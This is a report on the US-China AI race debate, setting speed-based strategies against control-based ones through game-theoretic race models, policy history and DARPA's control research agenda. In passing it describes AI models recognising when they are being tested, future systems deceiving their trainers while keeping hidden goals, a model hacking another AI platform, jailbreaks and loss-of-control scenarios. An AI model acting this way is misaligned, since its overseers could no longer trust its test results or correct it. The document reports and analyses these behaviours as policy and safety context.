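# Winning the AI race by controlling AI: the case for safety as a United States advantage, and the case for speed

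## What winning an AI race is taken to mean

Since the late 2010s, many American politicians, officials and technology executives have described the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race between the United States and China. They disagree about what would win it. The speed argument is that the country that builds and deploys AI fastest takes the lead, so anything that slows a country down is a disadvantage. The control argument is that a country leads only if it can reliably control the AI systems it builds, meaning that people can direct, correct and stop them. On this view, work on control is part of competing. Other writers deny that there is a race, or that anyone could win one.

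A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, both American, were frontier models in July 2026. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has published its weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training. The developer cannot recall the model once it is published. Most leading Chinese companies publish their best models this way, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of those responsible for them and nobody can readily stop them. Export controls are United States rules that limit sales of advanced chips, and of the machines that make them, to China and some other countries.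 They matter because developers need very large numbers of these chips to train frontier models and run them for customers.

### How the race language reached Washington

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology and defence circles noticed immediately, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the idea. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) turned their unease into official advice in its final report of 1 March 2021. Congress had created the commission three years earlier, according to CNAS's *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

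Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* said that "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China" and asked for $40 billion in federal AI research as a down payment. They also called the contest one of values, and pointed to China's use of AI for surveillance and repression. But the commissioners did not want a complete break with China. In NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, they recommended a regular high-level dialogue with Beijing on emerging technologies and warned that cutting research and business ties could seriously harm Americans. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) also has a chapter on "justified confidence" in AI systems, which deals with whether they can be trusted, so both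 sides of the later dispute over speed and safety appear in the same document.

The Biden administration imposed broad export controls in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. After the release, according to Transformer, the belief spread among officials that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever had it first permanent dominance. Some of President Trump's advisers later abandoned this view but still described AI as a race. Sriram Krishnan called imminent AGI a distraction. David Sacks, then the White House's AI "czar", defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The Trump administration referred to the race in the title of its 2025 AI Action Plan.

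Many of the people who spread this language stood to gain from it. Scale AI won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, and its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that America had to win the "AI war". Their interest does not make their claims false, and critics of the race have backers too. Transformer's main funder, for example, is a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks.

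### What would count as winning

A race suggests a finish line, a winner and a loser, and perhaps a decisive edge for the winner. Sam Roggeveen makes this point in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, where he discusses the China analyst Dan Wang's doubts. The most demanding idea of victory is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014 called a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough for complete world domination. Wang describes two ways a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, might provide this advantage. It might cripple an enemy's military command through cyberattacks, or keep improving itself until its owner's scientific lead became insurmountable.

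Wang doubts that either would happen in time, because Chinese laboratories follow American ones closely. Unless the advantage were decisive immediately, the United States would lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb. He prefers to speak of winning the AI future, which includes good models, electricity, manufacturing and diffusion (the spread of AI use through an economy). I think Wang's comparison needs a distinction that Roggeveen makes.

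The Second World War could have ended differently if another country had built the atomic bomb first, but it is less clear that coming second or third mattered in the Cold War. Whether AI is a race therefore depends on how powerful a weapon it becomes and how close the two countries are to war.

Even a modest claim that a country is ahead needs a measure. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country leads on, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in a frontier model turns into military domination. A country can be months ahead on test scores but behind in how many factories, offices and foreign customers use its models.

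### The speed argument

Some advocates of speed argue that being ahead matters because advantages in AI compound. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, takes this argument from Chris Brose, president of the weapons maker Anduril. Brose argues that each generation of AI becomes the tool for building the next, so a country that falls behind may never catch up. During the Cold War, by contrast, the United States could answer a Soviet lead in missiles by building more missiles.

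If both countries improved at the same percentage rate, the follower would stay the same number of months behind. A lead becomes unrecoverable only if leading itself raises the leader's rate of improvement and the follower cannot copy the leader's work. Copying is common at present. Chinese developers record the answers of American models and train their own models to imitate them, a technique called distillation.

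The other starting point is that the advantage goes to whoever has the most users. The Daily Caller opinion piece *China Could Win AI Fight* (2025) describes Beijing as competing to spread its technology cheaply rather than to build the best. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* argues that economic advantage comes from being first to diffuse AI across industries. Its evidence includes more than 700 million downloads of Qwen models from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. But it also opposes Washington's policy of maximum acceleration and denial of chips, so someone can accept that users matter most without concluding that every safeguard is a setback in the race.

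These two starting points lead to different policies on chips. The United States has reason to keep its best chips from China if having the most advanced AI brings compounding advantages. If the advantages come from having the most users, it has reason to sell the chips so that foreign developers come to depend on American technology. Sacks has used both arguments. 80,000 Hours quotes him saying that "every month counts" because the American lead is so short, and criticises him for pushing to loosen the limits on Nvidia's sales abroad.

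Another premise is that people learn to make AI safe by using it. Customers use a system in ways no tester thought of, developers see what goes wrong, and they fix it in the next version. A country that holds its products back delays this learning. The premise is most plausible for faults that people notice quickly and can undo. It is less plausible for an open-weight model with a dangerous ability, because releasing a new version doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

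The last step in the argument is that delay gives China both the lead and the lessons. The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay against AI safety regulation, called Chinese global dominance the greatest single risk of AI. This step holds only if China is close enough to take the lead and would not slow down if the United States did.

### The control argument

The control argument also has premises that a reader can accept or reject separately:

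1. AI gives power only to those who can direct it.
2. The methods that developers now use may not secure that direction as systems grow more capable.
3. Methods that do secure it also make AI more useful and more trusted.
4. The government should therefore fund these methods, and require them, as part of competing with China.

One of the most active advocates of this view is Judd Rosenblatt, chief executive of AE Studio, a company that does alignment research and offers it to the government. He set it out in full in a July 2026 Wall Street Journal essay, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe*.

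The columnist Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The AI arms race has a new front* that if Trump is right that "whoever wins AI, wins", success must mean systems that stay under control, because the fastest race car is useless without steering or brakes. The alignment company AE Studio makes the same point about national security and critical infrastructure, where unpredictable models are unacceptable. The security think tank FDD asked for stronger federal oversight of models that could escape human control in *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (May 2026). Taken literally, the claim that power is useless without control is too strong, since armies and companies benefit from many unreliable tools, but it is most convincing where one failure can do more harm than many successes do good.

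Developers now shape a model's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and developers train it towards the answers those people prefer. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. Rosenblatt objects that the dangerous knowledge remains in the weights, where users can reach it with a "jailbreak", a way of getting past the refusals. He adds that models can recognise when someone is testing them, which makes test results less reliable. AE Studio says that fewer than one in ten alignment researchers expect today's methods to solve alignment before AGI.

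Much depends on the claim that better methods also improve the product. Without it, the first two premises support caution even if it slows development, which is what advocates of speed fear. The capability, money or time that developers give up to make a system aligned is usually called the alignment tax. Rosenblatt (2025), in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, argues that the tax can be negative. His main example is RLHF, which companies adopted because it made their models better at their tasks. In the later essay he goes further and argues that the country that trusts its models most can delegate the most work to them, including work on the next models, and so "compound the fastest". He accepts the speed argument's premise about compounding but argues that trust drives it.

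However, RLHF is an awkward example for him because AE Studio lists it among the methods that change how a model behaves without aligning the underlying model. The benefits of this weak method justified the effort, but that does not show that a strong method would also be worthwhile.

Rosenblatt argues that companies need public money for alignment even if alignment pays, because the first versions of a new method can be expensive and funders neglect unusual ideas, of which only a few will work. In 2025 he proposed grants, computing credits and preference in federal contracts for companies that adopt good methods, without penalties for the rest. By 2026 he wanted the government to guarantee purchases of models that pass a demanding test and to pay for ten times as many alignment researchers.

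Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, takes a position between the two arguments. In GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*, he proposes that the United States build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first. Under this plan, the lead would give the United States time for safety measures that may slow it down.

Those who reject the race altogether would not count any of these plans as winning. In *Beyond the Space Race*, the former diplomat Max Scott notes that a moon landing gave the space race a visible end, while AI keeps improving and researchers have no agreed definition of AGI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin dismisses the claim that America must run as fast as possible because China will not slow down.

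### Three meanings of control

People in this dispute use "control" to mean three different things. The first is control over what a system does, meaning whether it follows instructions and whether people can correct or stop it. The second is control over who can obtain chips, model weights and technical secrets. The third is control over what companies build, how fast they build it and under which rules.

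In July 2026, the claim that the United States controlled its most advanced AI models was largely true if control meant control over access, but false if it meant control over the models' behaviour. Anthropic had not published the weights of Fable 5, and the Trump administration had been able to suspend the model for a time with a private letter. But users had jailbroken Fable 5 on its release, and OpenAI had just disclosed that one of its models had hacked another AI platform, as Rosenblatt recounts in the Hindustan Times reprint. Conversely, an open-weight model may do exactly what each user asks while nobody controls who uses it.

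Export controls affect only access to chips, so they may preserve an American lead but do not make American models more obedient. In November 2026 BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that administers the controls, extended them to chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in a data centre in Malaysia. The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based in China or have a parent company there, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

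Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. His concern was who directs AI, but a country could write the world's rules for AI and still be unable to stop its own systems. China's official phrase, that AI should remain "always under human control", is on its face about how AI systems behave. Thorbecke also connects it with politics, arguing that the Communist Party has little reason to tolerate autonomous machines that threaten its grip on power.

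Rosenblatt advocates the control argument, yet he calls control "a political fantasy". He means that officials cannot supervise AI closely or switch it off in time, and he wants systems that do what their designers intend without such supervision. His plan for American open-weight models follows from this, since it gives up control over access and relies on developers to remove dangerous abilities before release. But the control argument needs systems that people can trust to act alone and can also correct or stop if that trust turns out to be mistaken, and a system that meets the first requirement does not necessarily meet the second.

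## Early race models and the first calls to win through control, 2013 to 2024

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race between teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. They were writing about developers and did not mention China, but the same reasoning applies to two countries if each behaves like a single team. Economic models of AI races, such as *Racing to Ruin* (2026), still cite the paper.

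### How much safety a leader can afford

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. Only the winner's precautions then matter. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

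Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader takes safety s, the follower can win only by taking safety below s − D. Its AI then works with a probability of just under s − D, which is also the follower's expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

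So the leader sets its safety level at D/e, capped at 1. If it chose a higher level, the follower would cut its own precautions and overtake it, and a lower level would increase the risk of disaster for no benefit.

With enmity e = 1 and a lead of D = 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the probability of disaster is 70%. If the lead doubles to 0.6, safety also doubles to 0.6 and the probability of disaster falls to 40%. Halving enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead, since e = 0.5 and D = 0.3 also give safety of 0.6.

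These percentages are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues assume that an AI built without precautions is certain to cause a disaster, but an advocate of speed could put that risk far lower. They also give every team a payoff of zero after a disaster, which implies that a disaster harms them all equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out.

In the paper's model, the gap between the best two teams tends to shrink as more teams take part, so the leader has less room for precautions. The paper's formulas give an average risk of disaster of 67% with two teams and 83% with five, if capability ranges from 0 to 1, enmity is at its maximum and all teams know one another's capability.

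More information also increases the risk, which the paper describes as surprising. In the same two-team race, the risk is only 50% if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. These teams choose precautions for an average situation, whereas a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions.

But extra teams make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and the winner of a large field is rarely weak. When enmity between teams is lower, it can also be safer for every team to know all the capabilities than for each to know only its own.

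Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. They also suggest steering research towards kinds of AI where taking risks brings little reward. This is close to the control argument because it would change the technology instead of asking racers to restrain themselves.

### What changes if safety also improves the AI

In the 2013 model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. A reader questioned this in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, suggesting that developers have some incentive to be safe because their systems have to work in the real world.

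The following extension is this report's own and is not in the 2013 paper. Suppose that each unit of safety also returns a units of capability, where a is less than 1. A team's score is then c − (1 − a)s. The net cost of a unit of safety is 1 − a, which corresponds to the alignment tax. To overtake, the follower now has to take D/(1 − a) less safety than the leader, where before it had to take D less. The same comparison of payoffs gives

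leader's safety = D/(e(1 − a)), up to a maximum of 1.

With e = 1, D = 0.3 and a = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6. A method that offsets half the slowdown it causes therefore raises the leader's safety as much as doubling the lead would. The table gives the leader's safety for other values, all with e = 1.

| Lead (D) | a = 0 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
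| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the United States leads China by 0.3 and Congress requires American developers to reach a safety level of 0.5. If a is 0, the requirement sets American developers back by more than their lead, and China can win by taking fewer precautions. If a is at least 0.4, American developers can meet the requirement and stay ahead.

Much of the dispute between speed and control therefore depends on the values of D and a. Someone who thinks a is close to zero has good reason to work on the lead first, through more chips, more electricity and tighter export controls, while someone who thinks a is high has good reason to pay for alignment research. RLHF made models more useful as well as better behaved, which suggests that a is above zero for some methods. Distillation suggests that a large D is hard to keep.

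However, a only multiplies the lead. If the two countries are level, D is 0, and neither can adopt any safety measures without falling behind for any a below 1. The control argument therefore also needs some American lead, unless safety makes up for all the progress it delays. Rosenblatt's negative alignment tax would mean that a is above 1. If that were true of every safety measure, all the racers would choose complete safety without any law, and the government's main job would be to pay for inventing the methods.

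At maximum enmity, the leader is no worse off if the follower also has the better methods, because the follower can win only by taking hardly any precautions, and methods that reward precautions don't help it do that. At lower enmity, the leader can take more precautions if it keeps the methods to itself.

### Aschenbrenner: a lead buys time

Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which researched how to align AI systems more capable than people. On 4 June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay predicting that AGI could arrive as soon as 2027, as Kannegieter (2024) recounts in a critique of its assumptions. Its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, became one of the best-known arguments for an American race to superintelligence.

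He expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly build much more capable successors. The first country to go through it could do decades of military research in a few years. He compared this advantage to the Gulf War of 1991, when the American-led coalition, with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, won the ground war in 100 hours. He thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons, and that only a few months might be enough.

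Aschenbrenner wanted the same lead for safety. Developers might have to stop for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to check that they could still trust their systems, or give much of their computing power to alignment research. A country with a two-year lead could use six months of it this way and still be 18 months ahead, which he called "cashing in" part of the lead. He expected a country only two months ahead to race on without any margin for safety, because a six-month delay would put it behind.

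This is the 2013 result expressed in months, where D is the lead and s is the precautions the lead allows. He worried so much about spies because a theft could wipe out the lead and the time it gave for safety. He thought China could build data centres and power stations faster than the United States, and could easily steal the methods of American laboratories or even the weights of a finished model.

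In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader uses its whole lead for safety because it knows exactly how far ahead it is and has no other use for the lead. A real government may not know how close its rival is. If it also believes that a lead of a few months could bring permanent military dominance, it has a strong reason to keep every month it has. Aschenbrenner's argument for the military value of a lead therefore weakens his argument that the leader would give up part of it.

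He thought a treaty with China was "fanciful" because either side could break it with a secret crash programme and gain a decisive advantage within months. He wanted to offer China a deal only once it was clear the United States would win. Under this deal, China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of superintelligence, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

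In the model, these promises reduce enmity because they make an American victory less bad for China. Lower enmity would allow more safety at every stage of the race, including the dangerous period before anyone has won. Aschenbrenner would respond that China has little reason to accept a deal while it can still win.

*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner helps create the danger he describes, because if American officials treat AI as a contest for national survival, that contest becomes more likely. The model supports part of this objection. If a national effort raises D from 0.3 to 0.45 but also raises e from 0.6 to 0.9, the United States gets further ahead, but the leader's safety stays at 0.5.

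### The Center for AI Policy: no victory without alignment

On 19 August 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, answered Aschenbrenner with an early version of the control argument. *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024) agreed that the United States had to protect its laboratories from foreign hackers but argued that secure laboratories would not be enough, because Aschenbrenner's billions of artificial scientists would be useful only if they pursued American goals.

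The post gives two reasons to doubt that they would. Existing systems make mistakes that no army could accept, such as inventing peace treaties. Future systems might also deceive their trainers. RLHF works tolerably well while people are better judges than the model. But a system that could do ten years of military research in a few months would understand more than its trainers, and might learn to give the answers they want while keeping other goals. If an officer asked such a system to hack an enemy's servers, it might hack American ones instead.

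The Center for AI Policy's post compares misaligned AI to a missile that explodes on the launch pad, and concludes that safety doesn't trade off against geopolitical power because it is part of that power. But a country may need safety to make winning worthwhile and still be slowed down by it. In the 2013 model, the winner's expected payoff equals its level of safety, so a winner that takes no precautions can expect to gain nothing. The teams still cut their precautions because each fears losing. The post's conclusion would hold only if a were high, and the post offers no evidence that it is.

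The comparison with the missile also leaves out harm to other countries. The author writes that it would not matter if China built misaligned AI first, because such an AI makes its inventors less powerful. This is plausible if the damage stays in China, in which case the United States could wait for the Chinese project to fail. But if an uncontrolled AI would also harm other countries, Americans have a direct interest in how safe China's systems are, whoever is ahead.

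The group's draft law would have required strong precautions and outside evaluations for the most advanced models. Such rules could end a race to the bottom among American companies, since all of them would face the same requirements. The rules would not bind Chinese companies, so whether they would cause the United States to lose its lead depends again on D and a.

### A Manhattan Project, with or without alignment

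The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is a bipartisan body that Congress created in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China. It submitted its annual report, the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), on 19 November 2024 after a unanimous vote of its 12 members. The first of the report's 32 recommendations was for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

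The commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign large multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest of the ratings that determine which government orders suppliers must fill first. The recommendation did not mention safety, alignment or control of the finished system. Its definition of AGI was also unclear because it set two different standards. It covered systems "as good as or better than" people but added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

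Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, explained the plan in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He thought it critical for the United States to be the first mover, and said the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies. The commission had left the details to the executive branch. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is loose here, since the government ran the atomic programme itself, while companies would build AGI and presumably understand it better than the officials paying for it.

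Mateusz, who studied the case for racing at the research group Convergence Analysis, repeats the criticism that the commission cited no evidence that China was trying to build AGI for a decisive advantage. He adds that an American crash programme might provoke the Chinese one it was meant to counter. By November 2025, the commission's top recommendation was no longer such a programme but a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

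Rosenblatt replied after Trump's election in *How Trump can make AI safe*, a commentary in the Las Vegas Review-Journal. He agreed with the commission on the urgency and the need for a Manhattan Project, but argued that unaligned AI would threaten American sovereignty as much as Chinese AI would. He therefore urged the government to fund many unconventional approaches to alignment at once. He argued that solving alignment first would give the United States lasting dominance, rather than victory in "a preliminary sprint toward an uncontrollable technology".

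His commentary asks for an initiative focused on alignment in the middle, but for one that prioritizes both capabilities and alignment at the end. The difference matters if money, computing power and researchers are scarce. An alignment-only project would use up part of the lead unless a is high, as Rosenblatt believes. A project for both would spend more on D and a together, but its managers would have to choose between them whenever a deadline approached.

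He also suggested that Trump negotiate with Xi Jinping, who had said that AI must remain controllable, and that the United States avoid moves that would make China see AI as a zero-sum race. Unlike the commission, he was therefore asking for lower enmity as well as better methods.

*A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, proposed a different project. The government would build models far more powerful than companies can afford, including some that may be dangerous, to learn what they can do years before they reach the market. Officials would get early warning, but an accident or theft could also happen earlier. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) later set out precautions for a project that the government controlled directly. Its first listed priority was to keep assessing how difficult alignment was proving to be.

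### The Manhattan Trap

All these proposals assume that the United States could gain from reaching AGI or superintelligence first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, December 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. For the sake of argument, it assumes that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

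From these assumptions they derive three dangers:

- **War.** If China expects an American superintelligence to make its nuclear weapons useless, it has reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the system is finished.
- **Loss of control.** A system that can defeat the world's armies would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. They are also more likely to lose control, because an advantage becomes decisive only if AI improves too quickly for rivals to catch up, and safety researchers would have just as little time.
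- **Concentration of power.** The few people in charge of such a system would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the American armed forces as they had over China.

The United States could avoid the first danger if China didn't understand what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to keep the project secret, but huge data centres are hard to hide. China might also hold back from attacking if it expected to win, but the race would then be so close that nobody had time for safety. China could erase the American lead by stealing the work, and would have more reason to attack if it couldn't.

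Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only out of fear that the other will. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for each country if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The table in the paper has the 2 and the 0 the other way round, which contradicts its text.)

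With these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees at least a one in nine chance that the other will hold back too. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that even far from perfect inspections could prevent a race. They don't expect arms control to work for AI in general, because its civilian and military uses are too hard to tell apart. A superintelligence project would be easier to recognise, since it would need the largest data centres. They admit that this could change if developers learn to spread training over many sites or train with much less computing power.

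The conclusion depends on how much a country gains by racing alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, a country would hold back only if it saw at least an even chance that the other would too. If it were 11, the country would race whatever the other did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner in effect assumes a high payoff, which is why he expects treaties to fail.

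Later models also differ on this. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), countries race however large the possible catastrophe is, because a disaster that would harm both countries whoever caused it gives neither a reason to let the other go first.

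### Would better control be a way out of the trap?

If American researchers found a way to make superintelligence reliably obey its operators, the danger of losing control would shrink, provided the method still worked on much more capable systems. But China would have no less reason to attack, since an obedient American superintelligence would threaten it at least as much as an unreliable one. The United States could promise to limit what the system did, but China would want to verify that it kept the promise, and inspections might reveal the secrets that kept the Americans ahead.

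A method that only makes a superintelligence follow instructions would worsen the concentration of power, because the system would help whoever gives the instructions, including someone planning a coup. Katzke and Futerman compare the problem to that of soldiers, who should refuse illegal orders. A superintelligence compatible with democracy would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions.

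Better control would also make racing alone more attractive. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% risk that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it builds. An agreement with inspections that cut the risk of China building it to 5% would give the United States a reason to hold back. If better methods then cut the risk of losing control to 2%, the United States would again have a reason to build. Better control therefore reduces one of the three dangers but can weaken the case for a treaty that would reduce all of them.

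But the trap applies only to a race to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman think the United States can pursue a general lead in technology without such a race. Control research on present-day systems doesn't threaten China's nuclear weapons, and it would be useful with or without a treaty. In AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a short version of the paper, they urge Trump to bring China into negotiations by taking a strong stand against any attempt to build superintelligence, including an American one.

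Mateusz considers what happens if the first assumption is wrong and AI gives nobody a decisive advantage. The United States has failed to impose its will on much weaker countries, such as Vietnam and Afghanistan, so even a large technological lead over China might not be enough. A race could then end in a standoff like the Cold War, with powerful military AI on both sides, some of it perhaps controlling nuclear weapons. Each country would be safer if the other's systems were reliable too.

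## Speed and deployment become United States policy, January to July 2025

President Trump began his second term by removing AI rules, rather than launching a Manhattan Project for AGI or for alignment. On his first day, 20 January 2025, he revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government. Three days later he signed an order titled *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), whose stated policy was "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, suspend or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy, and write an action plan within 180 days. The word "safe" appears once in Trump's order, in the title of Biden's.

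Vice President JD Vance promoted the policy abroad on 11 February, at an AI summit in Paris. He said he was there to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, which had been the title of the conference a couple of years earlier, according to GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). He warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry, the Los Angeles Times reported in *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). He also refused to sign the summit's final statement, according to Deseret News (2025). The free-market think tank R Street welcomed the speech in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* as a case for "permissionless innovation", the principle that people may try a new technology without first proving it safe.

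The Trump administration then changed who could buy American chips. In its last days, the Biden administration had issued an "AI diffusion" rule that sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced AI chips freely, most other countries could buy limited numbers, and China and other adversaries could buy almost none. Sacks objected that nearly 200 pages of regulation kept even close partners from adopting American technology. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule.

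That same week, Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia agreed to sell 18,000 of its newest chips to Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company. Trump announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The Gulf states had money and electricity, and the administration wanted them to build on American technology before China could offer them its own. Critics replied that these governments also had close ties with China, so nobody could be sure who would end up using the chips.

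On 23 July the administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning "non-negotiable" in a statement that the law firm Katten reprinted in *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*. The Plan's premise, which the White House repeats on its *AI Action Plan* website, is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap the economic and security benefits. The introduction, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) annotates, compares this contest to the space race.

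The Plan's full text is in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Most of its recommendations aim to develop AI faster and spread it more widely. Under the Plan, agencies should repeal rules that hinder AI, open federal land to data centres and withhold AI funding from states with burdensome AI laws, although states should stay free to pass "prudent" ones. The government should also support open-weight models and sell allies the whole American "stack" of chips, models, applications and standards.

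### Control research in the Action Plan

The Plan also contains a short version of the control argument. The administration wrote that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, so its behaviour is hard to predict and the armed forces cannot easily use it where lives are at stake. It added that breakthroughs in understanding and controlling AI would let the United States use it more fully in national security. The argument had advocates while officials were drafting the Plan, including IFP, a think tank that proposed research "moonshots" on AI reliability and security when it answered the government's request for advice in February 2025.

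The administration recommended that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, lead a programme on interpretability (finding out how a model produces its answers), control, and robustness against inputs attackers design to make a model fail. It also recommended that the next national plan for AI research give these subjects priority, and that agencies invite outside experts to "hackathons" to look for weaknesses in AI systems. The section on this research includes no funding amount or deadline.

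DARPA's AI Forge programme took shape slowly. DARPA held a workshop in January 2026 with eight AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. It published a research agenda, *AI Forge* (2026), in June, more than ten months after the Plan. It runs the programme with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and CAISI, the government body that tests AI models. University teams will get access to powerful models and computing power, and NSF (2026) expected a forum under a nonprofit to open that summer. According to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, the organisers were still asking universities what they could do, and a call for short proposals and a first "Pitch Day" were to follow.

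DARPA defines control as techniques for building systems that reliably execute human intent, which includes much of what others call alignment. Its agenda shows what the work would involve:

- Models should recognise when they are out of their depth and ask a person for guidance.
- Secure "sandboxes" should limit what an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself) can do, on the assumption that the agent may not be trustworthy.
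- Operators should be able to correct an agent while it is working, without stopping the mission.
- Tests should predict how an agent will behave in the field, even if it has learned to recognise that someone is testing it.

DARPA wrote that private industry neglects these problems because solving them brings no immediate commercial payoff. This supports the control argument's case for public money but fits badly with its claim that alignment pays for itself. DARPA also acknowledged that requiring a second system to approve every action an agent takes could cause prohibitive delays, so it suggested advance approval only for high-stakes actions and later checks for the rest. It was looking for methods with a higher a, which in the 2013 race model is the share of the slowdown that a safety measure makes up for.

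In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, summarized the Plan to Congress as three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy and exporting American technology. Control research was not among them. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, counted 103 recommendations in the Plan in its audit *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). By 27 August 2026 the administration had completed seven, partly implemented 54 and was still working on nine. The auditors could not verify the other 33 from public records. They found the most progress where an agency could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document, so a high count is weak evidence of results.

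In June 2026, Trump added a more security-minded order, Executive Order 14409. Under it, the administration opened a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, which uses frontier models to detect software flaws faster, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report August 2026 Edition* (2026). In *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, Whitford and Dress (2026) judged that the White House's response to security weaknesses had by then departed from the AI Action Plan and unsettled markets.

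### Why the faster country might win

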